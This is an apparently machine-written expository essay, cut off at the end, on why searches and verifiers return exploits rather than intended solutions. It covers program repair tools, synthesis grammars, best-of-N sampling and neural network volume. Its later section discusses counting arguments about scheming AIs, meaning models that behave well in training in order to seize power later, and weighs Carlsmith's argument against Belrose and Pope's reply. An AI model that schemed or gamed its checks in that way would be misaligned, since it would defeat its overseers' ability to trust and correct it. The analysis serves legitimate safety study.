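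Faster machines would shorten the 12-hour runs that found no patch, and some of those five defects would then get a correct one. But they would not help with defects where the search reaches a wrong patch first. Long and Rinard found that in all 16 search spaces, the tools reached a plausible but wrong patch first on more defects than they timed out on.

### Two orders through the same space

SPR and Prophet search identical spaces with identical tests, so the ratio of wrong to right patches is the same for both. They differ only in the order in which they try candidates. SPR follows rules that Long and Rinard wrote by hand, such as starting with patches that change only a condition. Prophet uses a model trained on correct patches by human developers to estimate each candidate's probability of being correct, and tries the most likely first.

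The standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 defects. A correct patch came first for 11 of them with SPR and for 15 with Prophet. A template is a patch with some details still open. On the PHP defects, the first template that could produce a correct patch was on average 7,370th in SPR's order and 3,522nd in Prophet's.

Long and Rinard also imagined a developer who reads up to ten plausible patches per defect and stops at a correct one. In the standard space, that developer would have repaired 14 of the 24 defects after reading 98 patches from SPR, or 16 defects after reading 84 patches from Prophet. If the developer had read the same plausible patches in random order, they would have repaired about 12 defects after reading between 121 and 126 patches.

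Both tools therefore did better than the ratio alone would predict. The seven other programs had 365 wrong plausible patches for each correct one, so a random choice among all their plausible patches would almost never be right. Yet Prophet's first choice was right for 5 of the 6 defects in these programs that had a correct patch in the search space.

Prophet's learned order lost its advantage over SPR's order as the search space grew. With richer conditions and 200 statements, each tool ranked the correct patch first for 11 defects. In the largest space, SPR did so for 7 and Prophet for 6. On the PHP defects, adding richer conditions at 200 statements lost Prophet three defects and SPR none. The same new candidates therefore blocked correct patches in one order but not the other, which a count of wrong and right patches would not have predicted.

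Long and Rinard use the counts to explain why earlier repair tools did so badly. Previous work had found that GenProg's search was no better than random search, which is unlikely to find a correct patch first when wrong ones are so much more common. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 5 were correct, compared with 4 of 44 for RSRepair and 3 of 27 for AE, two similar tools. Most of these plausible patches amounted to deleting part of the program. If the failing test is nearly the only one that runs some code, removing that code often makes the whole suite pass. Kali, which only removes functionality, performed at least as well as the more elaborate tools before it.

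### Larger grammars in program synthesis

Padhi and colleagues studied the same kind of growth in syntax-guided synthesis, where the specification is a logical formula rather than a test suite. In the tools they examined, a learner proposes an expression that fits all its examples so far. A verifier then either proves that the expression meets the specification or returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the expression fails, together with an acceptable output. The learner adds the counterexample to its examples and tries again.

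They gave five such tools 180 problems. Each problem was to find a loop invariant, a statement that holds before a loop starts and after every pass through it, and that is strong enough to prove the program's intended result. Every tool got each problem with six increasingly rich grammars, from equality between variables and constants to arbitrary integer arithmetic, and had 30 minutes to solve it.

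Richer grammars made some problems solvable. They also made every tool fail on problems it had solved with a simpler grammar, and each tool had more of these failures as the grammar grew richer. Adding multiplication by a constant to the grammar made the solver CVC4 fail on 21 problems it had solved before.

Padhi and colleagues examined one of the tools, LoopInvGen, to see why. On a problem called fib_19, a grammar with only equalities could not express a solution. Adding comparisons such as "less than" let the tool find one in 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds. Allowing addition and subtraction as well raised this to 57 rounds and about 2.5 seconds. Multiplication between variables raised it to 76 rounds and 55 seconds, and the richest grammar to 88 rounds and 68 seconds. With the richest grammar, the tool found exactly the same invariant that it had found in 57 rounds with a simpler grammar,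 but along the way it proposed meaningless expressions with products of several variables that happened to fit the examples.

Across all 180 problems, LoopInvGen was slower with the richer grammar in 65% of the pairs of successful runs. In about two-thirds of the slower cases, the number of rounds was unchanged, so the larger space took longer to search. In 27% of the slower cases, the number of rounds rose because the learner proposed more expressions that the verifier then refuted.

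Their *no-free-lunch* theorems show that no learner, however cleverly designed, avoids this entirely. The counting argument can be illustrated with the small example of the 81 functions, in which x and y are 0 or 1 and the result is 0, 1 or 2. Because the learner is deterministic, the counterexamples it has received determine its next proposal. If it may receive at most one, there are 13 possible histories, one without any counterexample and 12 with one (four inputs times three outputs). The learner can therefore propose at most 13 different functions. If the grammar can express all 81, the learner can never propose at least 68 of them, so it fails on any specification that demands one of those.

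In general, with m counterexamples, |X| inputs and |Y| outputs, the number of histories is the sum of |X|!·|Y|^i/(|X| − i)! for i from 0 to m. If a grammar can express more functions than there are histories, every learner fails on some solvable problem when limited to m counterexamples. Another learner could solve that problem by proposing the right function first, so no learner is best for all problems. The theorem is a worst-case result and gives no estimate of how often a real problem is that hard for a real tool.

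Padhi and colleagues also define the potential for overfitting as the number of spurious expressions in the grammar, those that fit a given set of examples but violate the specification. Adding expressions to a grammar can't lower this number. The verifier rejects every spurious expression, so these expressions waste time, as in the PHP runs that reached the 12-hour limit, but don't block correct solutions as some wrong patches did.

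Padhi and colleagues' measure does not count exploits such as x + y, and no number of rounds would remove them. If the learner's examples were the whole specification, as a test suite is for a repair tool, the spurious expressions would themselves be exploits, and a richer grammar would produce more of them. Padhi and colleagues note that their definition does not apply to tools that work from examples alone, because any program that fits the examples then counts as a solution.

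Their remedy is to run copies of a tool side by side, each with a different grammar, and take the first solution that any copy finds. This reduced failures in all five tools. They also built a version of LoopInvGen that interleaves the grammars within a single search. It solved 117 problems from a 2018 competition in 429 seconds, whereas the original solved 115 in 2,191 seconds. A tool can therefore get most of the benefit of a rich grammar without most of the delay. With a faulty specification, however, this remedy would favour exploits. For example, a copy with only x, y, 0, 1 and addition could not express the maximum and would return x + y almost at once.

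### Counts since language models

Both studies used older tools that searched through lists of edits or expressions, while today's repair tools mostly ask a language model for a patch. Wu and colleagues caution that the ratios Long and Rinard measured are specific to those classical tools. A language model can in principle write any program, so adding an operator doesn't widen its search space. Instead, people draw more samples, and the probability of each candidate changes from one model to the next.

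Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reaches the same result as the random-draw model for a system that draws many candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. As the system draws more candidates, its chance of success rises towards i/(u + i), the share of intended solutions among the accepted ones. Only a change in u or i can change that limit.

A model can often generate a right answer yet submit a wrong one. On 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, the chance that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer reached 98% as the number of samples increased. Submitting its most common answer succeeded at most about 43% of the time. Similarly, a repair tool can submit a wrong patch even when its search space contains the correct one, although here the wrong answer is submitted because it is the model's most frequent one.

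Iyengar also measured how often wrong programs pass, which is the closest result in this recent work to the density of plausible patches. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests. Iyengar treated the original tests as the verifier and the larger set as the truth. Across 17 models, the fraction of wrong programs that passed the original tests closely tracked the model's accuracy, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Two other sets of programming tasks showed the same pattern, which an earlier study had already reported. The models are all well behind those of 2026, and HumanEval+ is only a larger test suite, so some programs that pass it are probably wrong.

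Stronger models also write fewer wrong programs, so they can return a smaller share of exploits on tasks they usually get right, though possibly a much larger share on tasks they usually get wrong. Suppose Vicuna-7B got a task right 20% of the time and GPT-4o got it right 90% of the time (invented figures), and the tests accepted every right program. With Iyengar's pass rates for wrong programs, exploits would make up 5.7% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs and 3.3% of GPT-4o's. If the task was so hard that GPT-4o got it right only 10% of the time, 74% of its accepted programs would be exploits.

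### When later solutions are worse

The share of exploits for a single specification doesn't depend on the number of samples, but people rarely run a search on a single task. Over a mixture of easy and hard tasks, more samples can raise the overall share of exploits even though the share for each task stays the same.

Suppose that half the tasks are easy, with a 5% chance of an exploit and a 45% chance of an intended solution on each attempt, and that the other half are hard, with a 5% chance of each. At any budget, exploits make up 10% of the accepted solutions to easy tasks and 50% of those to hard tasks. After one attempt per task, most accepted solutions are to easy tasks, and about 17% of all accepted solutions are exploits. By the sixth attempt, nearly all the tasks still open are hard, and about 42% of the solutions accepted on that attempt are exploits. If the search continues until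 every task has an accepted solution, 30% of the accepted solutions are exploits.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured something close to this. They had models attempt mathematics problems repeatedly, checked the answers with an automatic verifier, and grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed before one passed. Human experts then examined a random sample of the accepted answers.

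| Attempts needed | Accepted answers that human experts judged wrong | Same, as judged by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% |
| 3 to 4 | 35% | 18.4% |
| 5 to 8 | 49% | 24.4% |

When the model needed five or more attempts, about half of the solutions the verifier accepted were wrong. Rao and colleagues also explain this by the mixture of tasks. If the verifier accepts wrong solutions at a steady rate, a problem the model almost never passes is probably one it almost never solves correctly, so an eventual pass is more likely to be a false positive. Many of these false positives seem to be lucky guesses, with a correct final answer but incorrect reasoning.

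In the last column, the reasoning model found only about half as many wrong answers as the human experts did, and a second, larger model found even fewer. Studies that use one language model to judge another therefore probably underestimate the share of exploits.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) makes a related argument about systems that submit the candidate with the highest score from a learned judge. It shows that on a hard prompt, for which the model produces few good answers, the chance of submitting a bad answer that the judge approves of grows with the number of samples. For a fixed number of good answers, each extra bad one is another opportunity for the judge to be wrong. This result concerns the chance of submitting an exploit, not the share of exploits.

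For patches from language models, the available counts are small. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) checked by hand 31 GPT-4o patches for Linux kernel bugs that had passed, meaning they prevented the crash. Ten had the same meaning as the official fix, 7 changed the right functions without addressing the root cause, and 14 had little in common with the fix beyond stopping the crash. The ratio of wrong to right is 2.1 if the 7 count as wrong and about 0.8 if they count as right. An earlier tool, CrashFixer, produced similar proportions.

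That is far from the hundreds of wrong patches per correct one in the 2016 study, even though "the program no longer crashes" is about as weak as a specification gets. The most likely reason is that Long and Rinard counted every plausible patch their tools reached in 12 hours, whereas the kernel researchers sampled patches that a model wrote. A model trained on human code presumably writes sensible patches far more often than they appear in a list of edits. Running both kinds of tool on the same bugs with the same tests would test this directly.

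More samples also seem to add little for easy repairs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), the researchers first generated 200 patches per bug and found that most plausible patches appeared among the first 30, so they generated only 30 in the rest of their experiments. They checked the plausible patches by hand against the official fixes. Stopping at 30 saves effort, and if the later plausible patches resemble the late answers in the mathematics experiment, it also leaves out the patches least likely to be right.

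## Which solution is found first: simplicity, ease and search order

Most people who use a search take the first solution the verifier accepts, but "first" can mean shortest, easiest or earliest. The *shortest* is the accepted solution with the smallest size in the language the search uses. The *easiest* is the one the search is most likely to propose or, where checking takes most of the time, the one the verifier checks fastest. The *earliest* is the one a search reaches first when it tries candidates in a fixed order.

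A search that tries expressions in order of size finds the shortest solution first, so it returns x + y (size 3) before it reaches any expression for the maximum (size 6 or more). A search that tries conditionals before sums returns the maximum instead. The maximum is the easiest solution for a language model given the request in English, although a shorter program would pass. The repair tools SPR and Prophet search the same space of patches, but they often return different ones only because they try the candidates in different orders.

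Checking time can also reverse the order. Suppose one accepted expression has size 5 and takes the solver a minute to verify, while another has size 7 and takes a second. A search that checks one candidate at a time, smallest first, returns the expression of size 5, but a search that checks hundreds in parallel returns the one of size 7 because its check finishes first. The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a search that gives a program n bits long a fraction 2^−n of its total running time, so a program that needs t steps finishes after about t × 2^n steps in total. One extra bit of length therefore delays a program as much as doubling t.

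The easiest single solution may also be of the kind that the search is less likely to find first. If a search proposes the maximum 10% of the time and each of the 23 exploits from the small example 1% of the time, the maximum is the easiest solution, but the first accepted solution is an exploit about 70% of the time.

### What is short depends on the language

A search by size finds the sum before the maximum only because the language has a symbol for addition and none for the maximum. Without addition, every expression is a single leaf or a conditional. No leaf meets the specification, and the only accepted expressions of size 6 are the two that compute the maximum, so the search returns the intended program. Without addition, the smallest exploit is "if x is at least y then (if x is at least 1 then x else 1) else y", which has size 11 and returns 1 when both numbers are 0.

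If the language has both addition and a built-in maximum operator, max(x, y) and x + y both have size 3, so size no longer determines which is found first.

| Language | Shortest accepted expressions | What a search by size returns |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and conditionals | x + y, y + x (size 3) | the sum |
| Conditionals only | the two conditionals for the maximum (size 6) | the maximum |
| Addition, conditionals and a built-in maximum | x + y, y + x, max(x, y), max(y, x) (size 3) | whichever operator it tries first |

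The specification is the same in all three rows, but a designer can change the result by adding one operator to the language. The explanation that a search returned x + y because it is the simplest solution is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the language.

### Why simple functions have more program texts

Levin's coding theorem, from the 1970s, relates the length of a function's shortest program to the number of programs that compute it. Take a programming language whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and in which no program is the beginning of another, so a machine can tell where each one ends. If coin flips choose the bits, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n. A function's weight is again the total probability of all its programs, so if the shortest has K bits, the weight is at least 2^−K.

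It is harder to see why the longer programs cannot add much to this. Suppose a function had a weight of 2^−10 although its shortest program was 50 bits long. Data compression relies on the fact that an outcome with probability 2^−10 can have a code word of about 10 bits, since common outcomes can have short names. A computer can estimate the weights of all functions by running every program side by side and recording the results, so one fixed decoding program can rebuild the whole code. That decoder followed by the 10-bit code word is itself a program for the function. Unless the decoder takes up at least 40 bits, this contradicts the assumption that the shortest program had 50. A function's weight can therefore exceed 2^−K by at most a constant factor, which depends on the decoder and is the same for every function. (Strictly, the theorem is about programs that print a finite output, so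 "function" here means a table of results over finitely many inputs.)

Drawing program texts of a fixed length with equal probability also favours simple functions. If a language ignores whatever follows the end of a program, one in 2^20 of all 1,000-bit texts begins with a given 20-bit program, and one in 2^30 with a given 30-bit program. The shorter program therefore has about a thousand times as many texts.

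The running example shows the effect on a small scale. If each expression is written with its operators in front, so that x + y becomes "+ x y", and each symbol is drawn with equal probability from the seven available (x, y, 0, 1, "+", "if" and "at least"), then "+ x y" has probability 1/7^3 and "if at least x y x y" has probability 1/7^6. Each function has two shortest texts, so counting only those, the sum is 343 times as likely as the maximum. Including every longer text up to size 9, such as those with pointless zeros, lowers the ratio only to about 315. The two shortest texts account for about 87% of the sum's probability in that larger count and 80% of the maximum's.

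So "the search returned x + y because it is short" and "the search returned x + y because more texts compute it" are largely the same explanation, and evidence for one shouldn't count again as evidence for the other. The two do differ in some cases. The theorem ignores constant factors, which can be decisive for short programs. For example, adding a built-in maximum gives the shortest texts of both functions equal weight. A kind of solution can also have a large total weight without containing any simple function. A million functions with 30-bit programs have together about the same weight as one function with a 10-bit program. And few practical searches generate programs by coin flips. A model that has learned from human code assigns programs quite different weights, which further training can shift.

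### Ranking programs that fit the same example

Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, provides a direct test of whether the shortest solution is a good guess at the intended one. The user specifies the task by typing the desired output for one or two rows of a spreadsheet. The tool looks for a program that produces that output, then applies it to the other rows. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who wants to put "Mr." in front of each name in a column and gives one example, with "Roger" as the input and "Mr. Roger" as the output. More than ten million programs in Flash Fill's language fit this example. Some copy the "r" of "Mr." from the end of "Roger", and would turn "Simon" into "Mn. Simon".

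Here the tool should treat a short piece of the output as fixed text, but in another of their examples it should copy such a piece from the input. A user wants "Mark Sipser" to become "M.Sipser", and a program that treats "M" as fixed text would turn "Louis Johnson" into "M.Johnson". The wrong program is also shorter, because it joins two pieces (the text "M." and the surname) where the intended program joins three. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (2018) has a similar pair of programs that agree on the example, but one turns "Yoshua Bengio" into "Y Bengio" and the other turns it into "s Bengio".

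Singh and Gulwani compared two ways of choosing among the programs that fit. The older rule picked the smallest and simplest program, with fewer joined pieces and simpler patterns. The new rule scored each program on features such as the length of a copied piece and how often a pattern occurs in practice. They trained the scoring on some of 175 real tasks from the Excel team and help forums, aiming to rank at least one correct program above every incorrect one, and tested it on the rest.

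| 123 test tasks | Smallest and simplest | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Right program after one example | 0 | 91 |
| Right program after at most two examples | 18 | 110 |
| Average number of examples needed | 4.17 | 1.49 |

The simplicity rule and the learned ranking chose from the same set of satisfying programs, so the ratio of wrong to right programs was the same for both. After a single example, the simplest program was wrong on every task. The learned ranking was right on 74% of them, even though wrong programs presumably outnumbered right ones on many. Singh and Gulwani trained the ranking on tasks of the same type, and one built for names and addresses might do no better than simplicity on other tasks. Still, the result shows that a search order informed by users' intentions can lead to very different results from those the ratio or simplicity would predict.

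### Repairs that delete code

Early program repair tools had almost no such information. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches reported for GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Among the plausible patches, 104 of 110 from GenProg, 37 of 44 from RSRepair and 22 of 27 from AE had the same effect as a single deletion, meaning the removal of a line or block of code or the insertion of an early return or exit. Many of the patches looked more complicated, but as with the padded sums, different texts made the same simple change.

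Kali, the researchers' own tool, can only delete a line or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or insert a return. It found plausible patches for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, 10 for RSRepair and 27 for AE. It found correct patches for 3 defects, compared with 2 for GenProg, 2 for RSRepair and 3 for AE.

Random editing may reach deletions so early because a deletion needs only a location, whereas an insertion also needs something to insert. Suppose a program has 1,000 statements, and a tool chooses with equal probability between deleting a random statement and inserting a copy of a random statement after a randomly chosen statement. There are 1,000 possible deletions, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000, and a million possible insertions, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million. Each deletion is therefore a thousand times as likely as each insertion,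 and about half the edits are deletions even though insertions make up nearly all the candidates.

Thin test suites let such deletions pass. Some of the benchmark's acceptance tests checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, not that its output was right. Some of the deletions introduced security vulnerabilities or removed functions that users would want.

GenProg's search space often contained no correct patch, though, so finding a deletion first did not usually stop it from finding a correct patch. When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed GenProg's incorrect patches and ran it again, it produced no patches. One reason they suggest is that its search space had few correct patches. SPR's richer space contained one for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's space. The other is that GenProg's search had little guidance. It favors candidates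 that pass more tests, but a typical defect had only one failing test, so no partial repair could score higher than the original faulty program. This probably explains why GenProg did no better than random search.

### Does training find functions in proportion to their volume?

Neural networks allow a closer comparison between random drawing and guided search. A network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually means *stochastic gradient descent*, which starts from random parameters and repeatedly nudges them to reduce the errors on a set of training examples. The parameter settings correspond to program texts and the training examples to a test suite. Every setting that labels all the training examples correctly is in the satisfying set, including those that get new examples wrong. A function's *volume* is the share of all settings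 that compute it, which is the weight it would have if the search drew parameters at random.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training finds functions in proportion to their volume. In their main experiment, networks learned to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. The researchers then identified each network's function by its answers on 100 other images. That leaves 2^100 possible functions, about 10^30, all of which fit the training images. They trained up to a million networks from random starts, counted how often each function appeared, and compared the counts with an estimate of how often random drawing would produce it. (The estimate uses a mathematical approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.)

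The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. The same few tens of functions out of 10^30 accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the new images was 1.61% for random drawing and 1.88% for training. If every function had been equally likely, over half of the networks would have made between 47 and 53 errors in 100, and only about one in 10^25 would have made 3 or fewer. Measuring volume therefore predicts the networks' success, whereas counting functions would predict almost certain failure. Mingard and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that random parameters strongly favour functions with short descriptions, a pattern like the one the coding theorem establishes for programs.

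Others disputed how far the agreement extends. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that networks generalise well mainly because well-behaved functions occupy more of the parameter space, and that gradient descent matters little. They supported it with "guess and check", which draws parameters at random until a network fits the training examples. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated this with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting parameters that Chiang and colleagues had used, gradient descent scored 83.6% on new images and guess and check 82.8%. Those starting parameters made gradient descent stall early. With standard ones it reached 96.3%, while guess and check did not improve. So gradient descent was reaching functions that occupy only a small part of the parameter space that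 fits the training examples.

Guess and check becomes too slow as the number of training examples grows, which limited Peleg and Hein to small training sets. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) avoided this limit by using a method from statistical physics that estimates how many parameter settings have a given accuracy without drawing them all. Its networks had parameters of only +1 or −1. The table shows the basic network's percentage accuracy on new images.

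| Training images | Digits: random drawing | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random drawing | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The advantage of gradient descent falls from about 30 points to 13.5 on the digits and from 27 to 9 on the clothing. The trend isn't perfectly regular (for a deeper network on the digits, the gap went from 25.7 to 8.3 and back up to 12.6), and these are small, unusual networks. But the trend would explain why Mingard and colleagues found so little difference with 10,000 training images. With few examples, many kinds of function fit and the search strongly influences which one is found, whereas with many examples most of the remaining volume belongs to functions that do well.

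The shape of the network also matters, but the results do not yet give a general rule. Peleg and Hein found that increasing width helped gradient descent but not random drawing, while increasing depth hurt both. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved that random drawing gets worse with width and better with depth in a simplified mathematical model of a network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think real training probably does not draw settings exactly in proportion to volume. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which training draws roughly in proportion to volume between different regions of low error but not within each region.

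Pakman and colleagues also argue that an explanation should not stop at volume. Whether a function generalises well depends on the examples it is later applied to, not on the training set, so saying that functions that generalise well have more volume comes close to restating the result. They regard the preference for simple functions as more basic. For programs too, this preference favours the intended solution only when that solution is simple.

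Random guessing can work surprisingly well when the intended function is simple, according to an argument that Pakman and colleagues review. If the intended function has weight p, guessing finds it after about 1/p attempts, so at most about 1/p wrong candidates are tested first. In the language with seven symbols, the maximum has a weight of about 1 in 47,000. If each test independently catches any wrong program with probability one half, fewer than one in a million wrong programs pass 20 tests, and the chance that one of them is found before the maximum is below 5%. The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, which by the coding theorem is roughly the length of the shortest program that computes the intended function. The argument fails for exploits that the tests can never catch, such as x + y under the faulty specification.

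### When does a count predict what a search finds?

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* uses a count to predict the results of AI training. A *schemer* is an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later for its own ends. Carlsmith argues that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour would serve that goal for the time being. In this sense there are "more" schemers that do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. The same reasoning would predict that a search will return an exploit because 23 of the 24 accepted functions are exploits.

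Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network that gives right answers on new examples has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that has only memorised its training examples can do anything elsewhere. By this argument, there are "more" networks that memorise, so training should produce one. They do the count for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples has over 430 million digits, and nearly all of them fail on other sums, yet such networks do learn to add. Other researchers have shown that training can also reach bad functions, by deliberately training networks that fit the training examples almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new ones.

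Belrose and Pope locate the mistake in the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. Its predictions depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Anything has a 50% chance if the outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't". *counting arguments in ai safety*, a later forum post, makes the same point with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the edge, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole disc. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what is being sampled. The ratio of exploits to intended solutions is ambiguous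 in the same way, since it depends on whether one counts functions or program texts.

A defender of the counting argument could say that goals are the right thing to count. Belrose and Pope consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle of indifference only to whatever causes or explains the rest. If an AI had a separate component that held its goal, and the rest of the system served that goal, it might be reasonable to spread probability evenly over the possible goals. They reply that training shapes the whole network at once, that such a separation would be inefficient, and that a "goal" summarises behaviour rather than causing it. When this part was criticised, Belrose wrote that it was only a fallback, and that the counting argument already fails for anyone who rejects the principle of indifference.

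Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version: there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up as a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantive weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid them. He concedes that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that the same argument could once have been made about memorisation, and that later evidence went against that argument.

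Their comparison is strong against the strict count and weaker against the loose one. A network that has only memorised its examples fails on new examples of the same type, and researchers routinely test for this and choose designs and training methods that avoid it. A schemer would pass those tests, since by definition it behaves well on everything that resembles training. It is closer to the program that computes the maximum everywhere except on (42, 42). Success on new sums shows that training tends to produce functions that continue the pattern of the examples, but does not directly show which of two such functions it will produce. Belrose and Pope have some evidence on this, citing a finding that accuracy in training also predicts accuracy on test sets that look fairly different. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes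 slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue.

A commenter on the forum post defends the counting argument by saying that, although there may be no single correct space to draw from, friendly goals take up a tiny part of almost any space not designed to favor them. The post's author replies that this is a counting argument about counting arguments and is open to the same objection. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs repeatedly. The author accepts that a count is some evidence, but weaker evidence the further it is from how training works. This is compatible with the commenter's view that most of the work lies in finding out how the details of training change the initial odds.

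The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Judging by the searches described above, a count predicts what a search finds when it counts the things the search draws and the search draws them with roughly equal probability. Early repair tools made random edits by drawing a location and a type of edit, and a count of those draws correctly favours deletions. For neural networks, the things to count are parameter settings, and their volume is a fair guide when there are many training examples but a poor one when there are few. A count of functions fails for networks, and a count of programs that fit one example would have been a poor guide to what Flash Fill's learned ranking returned. Training an AI does not involve drawing goals, so a count of goals is little evidence of what training will find until someone connects it to the parameters.

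In principle, we could compare the volume of parameter settings that make a network a schemer with the volume of those that don't. The method of Scherlis and Belrose is a step towards that. It estimates the size of the region around a trained network in which behaviour stays almost the same. They found smaller regions around networks that had overfitted and generalised badly. But each estimate covers only one region. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out about the volume hypothesis, a kind of solution can have a large total volume even when each of its regions is small, if there are enough of them.

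## When the intended solution is harder to reach than the exploit

Suppose a random search finds an exploit once in 1,024 candidates (2^10) and an intended solution once in about a million (2^20). The seven-symbol language had a similar imbalance, since random texts compute the sum about 315 times as often as the maximum.

Such a search can get stronger through a larger budget, which lets it draw more candidates, or through more *skill*, meaning search weights that make each draw more likely to produce an accepted solution.

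### More draws at the same odds

| Draws | Exploits, on average | Intended solutions, on average | Chance of finding exploits but no intended solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 98 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 977 | 1 | 39% |
| 10,000,000 | 9,766 | 10 | under 0.01% |

Between about a thousand and a million draws, the search usually finds only exploits. After a million draws, there is about a 61% chance that it has found at least one intended solution, but on average it will also have found nearly a thousand exploits. Exploits make up 99.9% of the accepted solutions on average in every row, as follows from the random-draw model. Someone reading the accepted solutions one by one would read an average of 1,025 to reach an intended one.

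If 10,000 draws produce no intended solution, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the probability of drawing one is below about 3 in 10,000. The specification may still have intended solutions, because one with odds of one in a million would probably not appear in that many draws.

### Better odds on each draw

Skill changes the odds themselves. The table shows what happens if it raises them by different amounts.

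| Search | Exploit | Intended solution | Exploits per intended solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| Both ten times as likely | 1 in 102 | 1 in 104,858 | 1,024 |
| Intended 1,000 times as likely, exploit twice | 1 in 512 | 1 in 1,049 | about 2 |
| Exploit 1,000 times as likely, intended twice | 98 in 100 | 1 in 524,288 | 512,000 |

If skill raises both odds equally, it has the same effect as a larger budget, and the ratio stays at 1,024.

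If skill makes the intended solution 1,000 times as likely and the exploit only twice as likely, the ratio of exploits to intended solutions falls from about 1,000 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The search now finds an intended solution after about a thousand draws, and a reader needs to check only three accepted solutions, on average, to find one. But the first accepted solution is still an exploit two times in three, and the search finds exploits twice as fast as before.

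The last row reverses the multipliers. Almost every draw is then an exploit, and the ratio rises to about half a million.

### Measuring the difference in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a way to measure how hard a result is to reach. He starts with a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of the outcome space, which can be a simple count if the space is finite. He then finds the fraction of the space occupied by outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that fraction. A result that random selection would match or beat once in 1,024 tries has 10 bits, and each halving of the fraction adds one.

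The number of bits depends on whose preferences we use. The specification's author ranks intended solutions above everything else, so an intended solution has 20 bits. The author considers an exploit no better than a rejected candidate, so any draw would be at least as good, and an exploit has 0 bits.

The verifier only separates accepted candidates from rejected ones, so exploits and intended solutions tie. Together they make up 1,025 of every 2^20 draws, so each has just under 10 bits. The remaining 10 bits, which separate the intended solution from the exploits, are roughly the logarithm of the ratio of exploits to intended solutions, and they do not come from the specification.

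A larger search budget supplies the missing bits only if someone can recognise the intended solution. The best of n random draws typically has about log2(n) bits, so a million draws give that person about 20 bits. If selection relies on the verifier, draws beyond the first thousand or so add nothing. Skill can also supply the missing bits. Once an improvement in skill cuts the ratio of unintended to intended solutions to 2, one accepted solution in three is intended, and picking it out takes only about 1.6 bits.

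A commenter on the post objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. Much later, another commenter distinguished power, which one can observe in the result, from effort, which depends on the number of steps in the search and the resources each step used. This distinction helps separate budget from skill, because a search can reach the same 20 bits with a million random draws or about a thousand skilled ones. Subtracting the logarithm of the number of draws leaves about 0 bits for the random search and about 10 for the skilled one.

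The figures also depend on the starting odds. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, makes this explicit with a default distribution, which can represent what we expect to happen if nobody acts. If the skilled search were the default, the intended solution would have 10 bits instead of 20. Yudkowsky concedes that we can't calculate exact figures for most real problems, and experiments on language models generally report pass rates instead.

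### When no intended solution exists

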